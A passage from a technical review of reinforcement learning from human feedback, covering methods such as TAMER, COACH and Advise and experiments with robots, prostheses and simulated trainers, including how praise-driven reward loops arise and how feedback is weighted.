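r(t+1) = 0.01 r(t) + r_h

Here r_h is the trainer's new signal, if there is one. As printed, the rule barely prolongs the signal. A press worth 0.5 is worth 0.005 on the next step and 0.00005 on the one after, so only 1% is left after 5 milliseconds. Pilarski and colleagues wanted to bridge a gap between milliseconds and seconds, which the rule can't do at this rate. They say they found a suitable rate by experiment, so the printed rate may not be the one their program used. With a rate of 0.99, half of the press would remain after 69 steps, or about a third of a second.

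Any rule of this kind also assigns the reward to what the arm does after the key press, whereas TAMER's delay curve assigns it to what the arm did before. The later timing does little harm while the arm holds a pose for several seconds, because the state barely changes. But during a quick swing between poses, the reward can go to a different part of the movement from the one the trainer liked.

### An actor that follows predicted approval

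A TAMER program scores every available action and takes the best, which is impossible when a joint can turn at any speed within a range. *Reinforcement learning combined with human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien and Ertel, 2012) and *Learning via human feedback in continuous state and action spaces* (Vien, Ertel and Chung, 2013) adapted TAMER to such problems. Their method, ACTAMER (Actor-Critic TAMER), still learns a model of the trainer's approval, but an actor produces the action.

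People successfully trained it on continuous-action versions of two standard problems, Mountain Car and Cart-pole. In Cart-pole, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole balanced. Vien and colleagues also combined approval with environmental reward, both one after the other and at the same time.

ACTAMER shows that a designer can use continuous actions without treating approval as an ordinary reward. An actor can learn from predictions of the trainer's approval just as it can from predictions of the return. Whether it should predict approval or return depends on what the trainer means by her signals.

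*Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Sheidlower, Short and Moore, 2022) tested CAIR, a later method for continuous actions, in two simulated robot environments. CAIR did better than leading reinforcement learning algorithms early in training, but its teachers were simple programs, so the tests don't show how well it would work when a person gives feedback late or not at all.

### Steering and judging a Nao

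Someone who wears a prosthesis has to control it and judge it at the same time. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016), in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, tried this with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao's right elbow bent and straightened in a programmed rhythm, and a 28-year-old man wearing an armband of muscle sensors flexed and relaxed his wrist in time with it. The learning program had to make the left elbow match the right one. Its state contained only the left elbow's angle and the man's muscle signal, so it had to learn how that signal related to the target angle. It adjusted the left elbow's angle slightly about every 30 milliseconds for 40,000 steps, or roughly 20 minutes.

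Mathewson and Pilarski compared four rewards:

- a constant reward of +1 on target and −0.5 otherwise
- a relative reward of +1 on target and otherwise a penalty equal to the size of the error
- human reward alone, with one key for +1 and another for −0.5
- the constant reward and the human reward added together

Human reward alone gave the largest errors. In simulation, the relative reward did better than the constant one, and adding human reward to the constant reward also reduced the error. The physical robot generally learned less well than the simulated one, but with constant and human reward combined, its error was within the range of the simulated runs.

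This result seems to count against using approval as the only reward, but the test was hard. Mathewson and Pilarski blame noise in the man's feedback and possible errors in the calculation that stretched it, for which they print the same rate of 0.01. He also had to keep flexing his wrist while he judged the robot, which they describe as mentally demanding. With only one participant, nobody can tell how much of the result was due to him.

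They then replaced the person with a simulated trainer to vary the stretching. In *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users* (2017), a program gave feedback on a small share of the steps. This feedback was correct 60% to 90% of the time and was added to a programmed reward. Without feedback, the average error late in training was 0.22 radians. The best settings lowered it to 0.12, with a stretching rate of 0.5, which leaves less than 2% of a signal after 180 milliseconds. The worst raised it to 0.38, with a rate of 0.9, which leaves half of a signal after about 200 milliseconds.

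So stretching feedback too far may be worse than no feedback. However, the best combination used feedback that was right only 60% of the time, and the worst used feedback that was right 90% of the time. These averages come from seven and four runs. It is hard to see why more accurate feedback would do harm, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, had 13 people train a simulated Nao robot. Each person did three versions of the task: steering only, judging only, and both together. Every version also included a programmed relative reward. The final errors did not differ significantly between the versions. The result is weak evidence about the value of approval, because the programmed reward was enough to teach the task on its own.

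The study is more informative about what happens when wearers must steer and give feedback at the same time. Participants tended to give less feedback when they also had to steer, though this difference was not significant either. They gave noticeably less whenever the target arm began to move, because they were busy correcting their own wrist, and resumed once the target arm was still. Their muscle signals lagged the robot's movements by about 660 milliseconds, or about 20 learning steps. An algorithm that learns from a wearer's approval is therefore likely to get the least feedback during transitions, when it has the most to learn, and its feedback may arrive many steps late.

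### Ten people rate a paralysed arm

People with a high spinal cord injury can lose all movement below the neck even though their arm muscles still respond to electricity. Functional electrical stimulation moves the arm by applying current to the nerves and muscles, and a controller has to calculate how much current each muscle needs. In *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*, Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) simulated such an arm with a shoulder, an elbow and six muscles. To imitate muscle wasting, they halved the strength of the three muscles that bend the arm.

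The policy set six stimulation levels every 20 milliseconds. It began as a copy of a conventional controller, which Jagodnik and colleagues had tuned for the arm at full strength. With the weakened muscles, that controller succeeded in only about 40% of reaches. A reach counted as a success if the hand was in the target zone for at least the last tenth of a second.

Ten people without paralysis each watched 2,500 animated reaches in five sessions of about an hour. Each reach lasted two seconds, and the person then had four seconds to rate it from −2 to +2. Reaction time is not a problem here because the program waits for the rating, which applies to the whole reach. The critic still has to learn which of the 100 steps led to good ratings.

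The ratings were added to an automated reward that penalised muscle effort and distance from the target at every step. Jagodnik and colleagues multiplied each rating by 20 and added it to the reward for the last step of the reach. They compared this with the automated reward alone, and with the automated reward plus artificial ratings from a short program, which gave +2 if the hand stopped in the target zone with little overshoot and −2 if it overshot badly.

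From the second session onwards, controllers that received human ratings outperformed those that received only the automated reward. By the end of the fifth session, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0001). Jagodnik and colleagues then switched learning off and tested the controllers on 500 new reaches.

| Controller | Successful reaches | Average time to settle in the target zone | Average overshoot |
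|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 43.0% | 1.36 s | 12.88 cm |
| Automated reward plus human ratings | 98.3% | 1.01 s | 12.83 cm |
| Automated reward plus artificial ratings | 99.2% | 0.95 s | 11.58 cm |

The artificial ratings did slightly but significantly better on all three measures. They had an advantage because the program that produced them used the same criteria as the test, namely whether the hand stopped in the target zone and how far it overshot. The human raters could choose their own criteria, such as whether a movement looked natural, which the test did not measure. So the experiment could not detect the main benefit a person might bring.

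The study also had no group of controllers that learned from human ratings alone, so it shows that ratings can improve on a programmed reward, which agrees with the simulated Nao results, but not that they can replace it. The improvement took about five hours per person, compared with under ten minutes for the prosthetic arm.

Jagodnik and colleagues recommend using artificial ratings to train a controller in simulation, then letting the paralysed user adjust it with her own ratings. They had not tried this. They foresee a difficulty because the artificial ratings rose steadily as the controllers improved, while the human ratings rose only a little and not consistently. A critic trained on artificial ratings would predict higher ratings than a person is likely to give, and might treat the user's normal ratings as signs of poor performance.

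### Powered limbs in 2026

Two recent projects apply reinforcement learning to devices that people wear, and both rely mainly on a programmed reward. In *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions*, Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) tuned a commercial prosthetic knee for three people without amputations, who wore it on an adapter. Every six strides, the program adjusted four settings that a prosthetist would normally adjust by hand. It reached its goal after 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. The reward was a formula that penalised large adjustments and differences between the knee's angles and preset targets, and it did not include the wearer's opinion. This works well when a clinician can specify how the knee should move, but it does not help a wearer whose goal nobody can express as angles.

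Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, used wearers' preferences to tune a device that helps the hips bend and straighten during walking. The program first learned when to apply force by training in simulation with a programmed reward and a model of human muscles. Each of six able-bodied wearers then walked with different settings and said aloud which of two they preferred. The program used these answers to estimate the best values of only two numbers, the strength of the help with bending and the strength of the help with straightening.

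In both projects, the fast control of the joint is already in place before the wearer puts the device on. Only a handful of settings remain to be learned, and they stay fixed for several strides or longer, so the wearer has time to notice their effect before she gives an opinion. Li and colleagues also ask her for a comparison instead of a score, so their program never has to convert a rating such as "good" into a number.

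## Do people give feedback the way the algorithms assume?

A program that turns a trainer's "good" into a number relies on an assumption about what the trainer meant. The most common assumption is that the trainer is giving ordinary reward. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* by asking people to train a simulated robot and recording how they used the reward signal.

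### Baking a cake with Sophie

Sophie is a robot in a video-game kitchen with a shelf, a table and an oven. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The game has about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

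Sophie's program used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, with γ set to 0.75. The trainer could drag the mouse up or down at any time to send a reward between −1 and +1. She could also click on an object first to show what the reward was about. The program ignored these clicks, which Thomaz and colleagues included only to find out what people were trying to communicate.

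Eighteen people played, and each was paid between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. Their experience of machine learning varied widely. All but one taught Sophie the task, so the reward signal was good enough to teach with, but people used it in ways Q-learning does not allow for.

Many players rewarded actions that had not happened yet. The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players sent rewards about the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Sophie has no correct step to be praised for when she is facing an empty bowl on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues concluded that these players were pointing out what to pick up next, and several players confirmed this in interviews. Q-learning credits a reward to whatever has just happened, so if Sophie turns the wrong way and the trainer then rewards the bowl as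 a hint, the program learns to turn the wrong way.

Players also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still behaving almost at random, so Sophie's progress can't explain this preference. They may have wanted to encourage Sophie, and several believed that it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't react to it immediately.

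Thomaz and colleagues also expected the amount of feedback to fall over time, as it had with Cobot, but it rose over the first three quarters of training, until many players were sending about one reward for every action. Players explained that they had come to see that their rewards worked, even though Sophie seemed to improve in sudden jumps. Many stopped clicking on objects after correctly working out that the clicks had no effect. Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than late ones, so the additional rewards came when they were less useful.

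### Changing the game to suit the players

The next versions of the game gave each of these habits an outlet. In one, players could right-click an object to tell Sophie to choose an action involving it, which separated hints from rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) report in a second paper titled *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that this significantly improved learning on several measures. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing their 2008 article on the whole series of experiments, says hints reduced the number of actions Sophie needed by 39%. That figure seems to come from an expert who trained 20 Sophies under a strict best-case procedure, not from ordinary players. With hints from ordinary players, Sophie also learned in fewer actions and failed less often.

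Hints are most useful when the program is undecided. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) had Sophie look at each object it was considering before it acted, so a long series of glances showed uncertainty. Players who saw the glances gave 48% of their hints when Sophie had three or more equally good options, compared with 36% for players who did not see them.

In another version, Sophie responded to punishment (a reward below −0.25) by reversing its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. Thomaz tested this version online with 97 players.

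| Average per training session | Ordinary Sophie | Sophie with "undo" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failed attempts before the first cake | 6.4 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first cake | 208.86 | 164.93 | 21% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42 | 13% |
| Actions in total | 255.68 | 224.2 | 12% |

The difference in total actions could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but the other differences are unlikely to be. The drop in failures would matter most on a physical robot, because repeated failures could break it. However, some actions have no opposite. For example, Sophie could not take the eggs out of the flour.

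In another version, players could aim a reward at Sophie itself as well as at the state of the kitchen. MacQuarrie reports that praise and punishment then evened out, which supports the idea that some of the earlier praise was encouragement. The announcements that Knox and colleagues built into Nexi address the same habit as the right-click.

### Praise and endless loops

A generous trainer can do harm if the program adds up her praise. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, and the task ends when it gets there. The trainer gives it 0.5 for each step towards the door. The robot can also turn in circles, which earns an average of 0.2 a step, because she praises it whenever it faces the door and doesn't always object when it turns away. The two returns are:

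route = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ²

loop = 0.2 + 0.2γ + 0.2γ² + … = 0.2 / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9, the route to the door has a return of 1.355 and the loop has a return of 2.0, so a program that maximises the return will circle forever. With γ at 0.5, the returns are 0.875 and 0.4, so the robot goes to the door. The loop has the higher return once γ is above about 0.84.

The trainer's judgments are sensible here, since she gave each step of the route more than twice as much reward as each step of the loop. The loop earns more in total only because it never ends. If she had given 0.3 less on every step, the route would earn 0.2 a step and the loop −0.1, and the robot would go to the door whatever the value of γ.

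Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops positive circuits. They had reason to expect them because they found that, of 46 people who had trained TAMER programs on Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 had given more praise than punishment in total and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose programs could not clear ten lines a game had given mostly praise.

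They also noticed that researchers who learned from human feedback had been choosing low discount factors (γ) without explaining why. With a programmed reward, γ is rarely below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7, Sophie 0.75 and TAMER 0. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its time steps were so short that a reward one second away counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one. The drawback of a low γ is that the trainer has to do the looking ahead.

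### When does looking ahead work?

Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER to separate the effect of γ from that of poor planning. Like TAMER, it learns to predict the trainer's approval, but it treats the predictions as rewards and plans with them. Its planning method, value iteration, recalculates the return available from every state about 40 times for each action the program takes. People recruited online trained it to cross a 30-cell maze whose shortest route takes 19 moves.

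Knox and Stone also varied whether the task was *episodic* or *continuing*. In an episodic task, no reward counts after the program reaches the goal. In a continuing task, the program returns to the start after reaching the goal and rewards keep adding up, which makes the route worth more than the loop. With γ at 0.9, a robot that goes back to the start each time it reaches the door earns about 0.5 on every step indefinitely, which is worth 5.0, compared with 2.0 for the loop.

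| Task | Source of the feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, episodic, γ from 0 to 1 | Approval models of 19 earlier trainers | With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance; at 0.99, 18 did |
| Maze, episodic, γ from 0 to 1 | 42 live trainers | Success fell as γ rose |
| Maze, continuing, γ from 0 to 1 | 107 live trainers | Similar success at every γ below 1 |
| Maze, γ at 0.99, full planning or mainly nearby states | 59 live trainers | In the continuing maze, planning mainly for nearby states raised the median time to first reach the goal from 70 steps to 250 |
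| Mountain Car, continuing, γ from 0 to 1 | The same 19 models | Better than the episodic version from γ = 0.3 upwards, but still poor above 0.9 |
| Maze with a pit near the start, γ at 0.99 | 59 live trainers | Full planning in the continuing version did best |

In the episodic maze, 35 of the 42 trainers left at least one loop that earned more praise than punishment. Some trainers noticed that praise wasn't working. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more punishment than praise, the opposite of what people do with TAMER. Half of those who mostly punished still left such a loop.

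Constant punishment would solve the problem in a plain maze, because the program would learn to reach the goal quickly, which ends the punishment. Knox and Stone therefore added the pit, which also ends the episode and is closer than the goal. A program that only minimizes punishment enters the pit instead.

Trainers in the continuing maze also benefited when the program looked further ahead. Knox and Stone took the programs that had learned the maze well and started them from each of ten cells off the best route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 programs reached the goal from all ten. When the best route was blocked just before the goal, nine of the 19 found another way round, compared with one of 14 programs trained with γ at 0.9 and none with a lower γ. So the programs trained with γ at 0.99 had learned something about where the trainer wanted them to go, as well as which moves she liked.

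Full planning, however, is only possible in small tasks. In a larger one, the program must focus on states near its current position. States it has never considered keep their starting value of 0, while praise has raised the values of familiar ones, so the program tends to stay where it has already been. In the episodic maze with the pit, the weaker planner did better than the full one, and Knox and Stone suspect this was because it was worse at finding the loops.

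They recommend a low γ for practical applications for now, and research into continuing tasks with a high γ. The evidence for the second recommendation comes mainly from one 30-cell maze.

### Would you praise this dog?

Both interpretations so far assume that the trainer's opinion of an action stays roughly the same as the program learns. But clicker trainers ask for more as the dog improves. Cobot's users and the Tetris trainers also gave less feedback over time, though they may just have been tired.

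*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed so that tiredness would not matter. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. After every step they moved a slider between −50 (harsh punishment) and +50 (generous praise), with "do nothing" in the middle. The dog could not actually learn, because the researchers had scripted its behaviour.

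For the first two walks, each person saw one of three dogs. The bad dog went straight across the green squares, the "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The table shows how people judged the first step of that detour.

| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
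|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, yet people tended to praise it in a dog that had been bad and punish it in the others. Their feedback depended on the dog's current policy as well as on the action. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback. TAMER fits a fixed function H(s, a), which can't return both +24 and −18 for the same step.

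### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than what the learner would do on average:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return if the learner takes action a now and then follows its policy, and V(s) is the return if it follows its policy from the start. Suppose a dog has three possible moves with returns of 1, 2 and 3. If it nearly always makes the worst move, V is about 1 and the middle move has an advantage of +1, so a trainer praises it. Once the dog has learned the best move, V is about 3 and the middle move has an advantage of −1. The best move now has an advantage of 0 because the dog already makes it, so on this account a trainer who stops giving feedback is satisfied.

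The dog experiment shows clearly that feedback depends on the policy, but if feedback matched the advantage, the "alright" dog would have received a response near zero, because it was only repeating itself. Instead, people punished it at least as hard as they punished the good dog for getting worse. Perhaps they were annoyed that two walks of training had changed nothing. They may have been judging the dog against the progress they expected rather than its average behaviour.

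If feedback is an estimate of the advantage, an actor-critic program has no need for a critic. In the prosthetic arm, the critic's prediction error δ told the actor whether a movement had gone better than expected. That error is itself an estimate of the advantage. The algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α is the step size, and π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. The gradient ∇π is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the trainer having fewer chances to judge actions that the program rarely takes.

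Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability, the policy gives each turn an adjustable score, and α is 0.1. The robot turns left and the trainer gives +1, which raises the probability of turning left from 50% to 52.5%. A +4 would have raised it to about 60%.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, this rule converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof also holds if the trainer overrates every action in a state by the same amount, so a general bias towards praise doesn't create the loops seen in programs that add up rewards. But the trainer can't see the policy and has to judge from what the robot does, so her feedback will match the advantage only roughly.

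### Two minutes with a TurtleBot

A TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot with a camera. MacGlashan and colleagues gave it five actions: move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It chose an action every 33 milliseconds, using features they had designed by hand to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4.

To deal with reaction time, the program applied each signal to what the robot had been doing six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. Like the prosthetic arm, it also used eligibility traces to credit earlier decisions. For signals of +1 and −1, the credit halved about every half second. For +4, it faded so slowly that a decision made two minutes earlier kept about 70% of it. This let the trainer correct a single movement or reward a whole sequence.

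COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes:

- follow the ball
- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

For the last one, the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. They first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

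TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two, and it kept forgetting what it had already learned. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to TAMER treating feedback as a value to predict. Suppose a burst of praise has taught the program to predict an approval of 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer confirms this with a single +1. Since 1 is less than 5, the program lowers its prediction for staying still, and if that prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward. The researchers consistently produced this failure on the TurtleBot. With COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do so.

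We can learn about this fault from the comparison, but not which algorithm is better overall. The only trainer was a co-author, who gave less praise as the robot improved, which fits COACH's assumptions but not TAMER's. MacGlashan and colleagues didn't report error rates or test people who knew nothing of either method. The robot also used a variant of the update rule that changes the actions' scores more directly than the rule in the convergence argument.

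### Trainers who do hand out rewards

Some tasks suit a program that simply maximises approval. MacGlashan and colleagues name the prosthetic arm and Cobot as two cases where this had some success. Neither task has an end. The arm moves from pose to pose for as long as someone wears it, and Cobot's chat room never closed. Knox and Stone's continuing maze suggests that this matters because finishing a task means losing future praise.

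The trainer's habits also matter. Someone who praises a robot only when it reaches its goal is giving something close to an ordinary reward. To learn from her, COACH would have to rely on its eligibility traces to credit all the earlier actions that led there. A program that learns her rewards and plans with them can also find a new route when the old one is blocked. COACH stores only a policy, so it can't plan a new route and needs more feedback to learn one.

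It is also uncertain whether people usually praise less as a learner improves. Sophie's players gave more feedback as training went on. In the continuing maze with γ at 0.9 or below, the best-performing programs tended to have the trainers who gave the most praise relative to punishment. Both results are closer to TAMER's assumption that good actions keep earning approval, but the sessions were short, and the trainers may have stopped before they began to take good behaviour for granted.

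No experiment here could isolate a trainer's natural habits, because people adapt to the program they are training. Sophie's players stopped clicking on objects when the clicks had no effect, and the maze trainers turned to punishment when praise made the robot circle. A method can therefore appear to match human feedback partly because its trainers have learned to give the kind of feedback that works with it.

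All of these methods also treat the size of a signal as meaningful. *Learning Something from Nothing* (2014) questions this because people give feedback in categories, by rewarding, punishing or doing neither. Converting these into +1, −1 and 0 assumes that a punishment exactly cancels a reward and that silence, the hardest of the three to interpret, lies halfway between them.

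## What changes if "right" and "wrong" are read as labels on the policy?

If a trainer's "right" has no natural numerical value, a program can treat it as evidence about which action is best instead of assigning it a number. This matters most when the task also has an environmental reward, because the program then has to weigh the trainer's feedback against the rewards it has received. Researchers first tried to combine the two while still treating approval as a number.

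### Eight ways to combine approval with a reward

The simplest way to combine approval with the environmental reward is to add the two, as Sophie's program did. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared this method with seven alternatives in Mountain Car. Nineteen people had trained the simulated car, and Knox and Stone used two of the resulting approval models, the best and one of middling quality. A Sarsa program then learned from the environmental reward for 500 episodes, aided by one of these models.

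| What the program does with predicted approval | Result compared with Sarsa alone |
|---|---|
| Adds it to the reward, with a fading weight | Better |
| Uses it as an extra input feature | Worse |
| Starts its estimates of return at a multiple of it | Slightly better at times |
| Adds it permanently to the estimates of return | Better |
| Gains an extra action, "do what the approval model prefers" | Better with the best model, much worse with the middling one |
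| Adds it to the estimates only when choosing an action, with a fading weight (*action biasing*) | Best total reward |
| Lets the approval model choose the action, with a fading probability (*control sharing*) | Second-best total reward |
| Rewards moves into states where the best available action has higher predicted approval | Little effect |

Action biasing and control sharing change which actions the program tries but not the rewards it records for them. If the approval model favours a poor action, the program takes it, collects the real reward and learns that the action was poor. The influence of approval also shrinks by 2% after each episode, so it halves about every 34 episodes and the program relies increasingly on its own estimates.

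Rewarding moves into better states had little effect. Knox and Stone suggest that a program can learn from approval which action is better in a given state, but not which states are better to be in. They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use information about states. If they are right about approval, it looks more like a comment on the policy than a reward.

These results come from one task and one learning algorithm. Where a method needed a weight or another setting, Knox and Stone tried four to six values and reported the best. Someone teaching a robot at home cannot run hundreds of episodes to find out how much weight to give her feedback.

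### How Advise turns labels into probabilities

Griffith and colleagues wanted to remove that tuning. Their algorithm, Advise, needs one number about the trainer, the *feedback consistency* C, the probability that a label is correct when it reaches the program. In their experiments, the trainer also has a *feedback likelihood* L, the probability of labeling an action at all, but Advise does not use it.

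Suppose that exactly one action in a state is best. If the trainer judges that action, the program receives "right" with probability C and "wrong" with probability 1 − C. For every other action, the two probabilities swap. The program can therefore assume that each action in turn is the best one and calculate how probable the labels it has received would be, multiplying by C for each label that fits the assumption and by 1 − C for each label that contradicts it.

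One "right" and one "wrong" for the same action contribute C(1 − C) whichever action is best, so they cancel out. Only the difference between them matters. Griffith and colleagues write this difference as Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels. If every action was equally likely to be best before any labels arrived, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that a is best ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

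Dividing every action's value by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the Δs leaves their proportions unchanged and simplifies the rule:

probability that a is best ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(a)

When C is 0.8, the fraction is 4, so each extra "right" makes an action four times as likely relative to the others. The program then multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and rescales the products so they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for an elbow that can bend, hold still or extend.

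| Action | Δ | 4^Δ | Probability from the labels | Probability from the program's own experience | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | 2 | 16 | 0.93 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Hold still | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Extend | −1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The program had favoured holding still, but three labels were enough to reverse this. Griffith and colleagues got the program's own probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program draws many random samples from these estimates and counts how often each action has the highest return to calculate how likely each is to be best.

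Multiplying is the correct way to combine two sources if their errors are independent. It also gives more weight to whichever source is more certain. If C is 0.5, the labels are random, so every action gets a weight of 1 and the program follows its own policy.

The same independence assumption applies to repeated labels, where it is harder to defend. Five "rights" from a trainer with C at 0.8 multiply an action's odds by 1,024. That is justified if each label's chance of being wrong is independent of the others. But a trainer who misunderstands a situation will probably make the same mistake all five times, and the program will count one misunderstanding as five pieces of evidence.

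### Tests with a simulated trainer

In the Pac-Man game, the program had to eat two pellets on a five-by-five board without meeting a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a four-by-four board with two cars and two water hazards. Winning earned 500 points and losing subtracted 500. A person had marked the best action in every state beforehand, and a simulated trainer used these marks to label the program's actions. Where several actions were equally good, Griffith and colleagues added a small penalty to all but one, so that every state had a single best action, as Advise assumes.

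They ran each method 500 times, for 300 episodes each time. In the next table, 0 means no improvement over Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, and 1 means the highest possible total reward.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always given, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
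| Always given, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Given 10% of the time, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Given 50% of the time, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The original table appears to have the values of L and C the wrong way round in the headings of the second and third conditions. The order here follows the text.)

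Advise has the best average in six of the eight rows. Its clearest loss is in Pac-Man when feedback is given half the time and is 80% correct, where action biasing scores nearly twice as high. Griffith and colleagues think action biasing gave the feedback too much influence, but that in this case this happened to steer the program towards the goal. Advise's main advantage is that poor feedback does it almost no harm, whereas control sharing does very badly when 45% of the labels are wrong.

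That comparison was partly unequal because Advise received the correct value of C in every condition, while the other methods kept settings that Griffith and colleagues had tuned for perfect feedback. They argue that the other methods have no setting that corresponds to C. They also tested this by varying the number that action biasing assigns to a label. In Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 helped when the labels were 80% correct but slowed learning badly when they were 55% correct, and in the latter case ignoring the labels worked best. So a designer who uses action biasing also has to know how reliable the trainer is, and then find a suitable number by experiment.

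She would have to search for settings again if the task were bigger. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a six-by-six board with four cars, which has 33,360 states, and kept every setting the same. Advise still learned faster than the program without feedback. The other three methods now made almost no difference, because the feedback's influence faded long before the program had learned the larger game.

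Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with wrong values of C, the assumed share of correct labels. When 80% of the labels were correct but C was set to 55%, Advise learned about as slowly as it did without feedback. With C set to 100%, it learned faster than with the true value. They warn that this faster learning was a feature of these games, and that too high a value can lead to a poor policy, especially if labels are rare.

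### Are the labels just values again?

In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that counting "right" and "wrong" turns the labels back into values, which Advise was meant to avoid. Griffith and colleagues replied that they use Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be best, and never mix it with the program's estimates of return.

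The formula can settle much of this. Taking logarithms of the combined policy gives each action a score:

score of a = log(program's own probability of a) + Δ(a) × log[C / (1 − C)]

Each net label therefore adds a fixed amount to an action's score, so the reviewer is right about the arithmetic. Advise resembles action biasing even more closely when the program uses Boltzmann exploration, choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated return and τ controls how random the choice is. Advise then has exactly the same effect as adding τ × log[C / (1 − C)] to an action's estimated return for each net label at the moment of choosing.

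The reply is also correct, because this bonus never enters the estimates. The program does not add up praise over time, so it has no reason to walk in circles to collect more. Griffith and colleagues saw such loops when they added feedback to the reward. In Frogger they had to make the feedback very small to prevent them, and Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. But action biasing also keeps feedback out of the estimates, so this can't be the difference between it and Advise.

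Advise adds a principled scale for weighting labels. Using natural logarithms, a label counts for 0.20 if C is 0.55, for 1.39 if C is 0.8, and for 2.94 if C is 0.95. If a trainer is right 55% of the time, an action needs about seven more "rights" than "wrongs" to gain as much as it would from a single "right" by a trainer who is right 80% of the time. Most of the first trainer's labels cancel out, so she has to give far more than seven to build up that lead. This scale explains why action biasing needed a different number for each level of reliability, and why Advise gained so little when C was set to 0.55, which gave each label a seventh of its proper weight.

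Two later surveys classify Advise differently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes it as interpreting feedback as direct policy labels, while *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) lists it among methods that use feedback as the reward. The 2019 description fits better, because Advise does not treat the labels as a quantity to maximize, as it would a reward.

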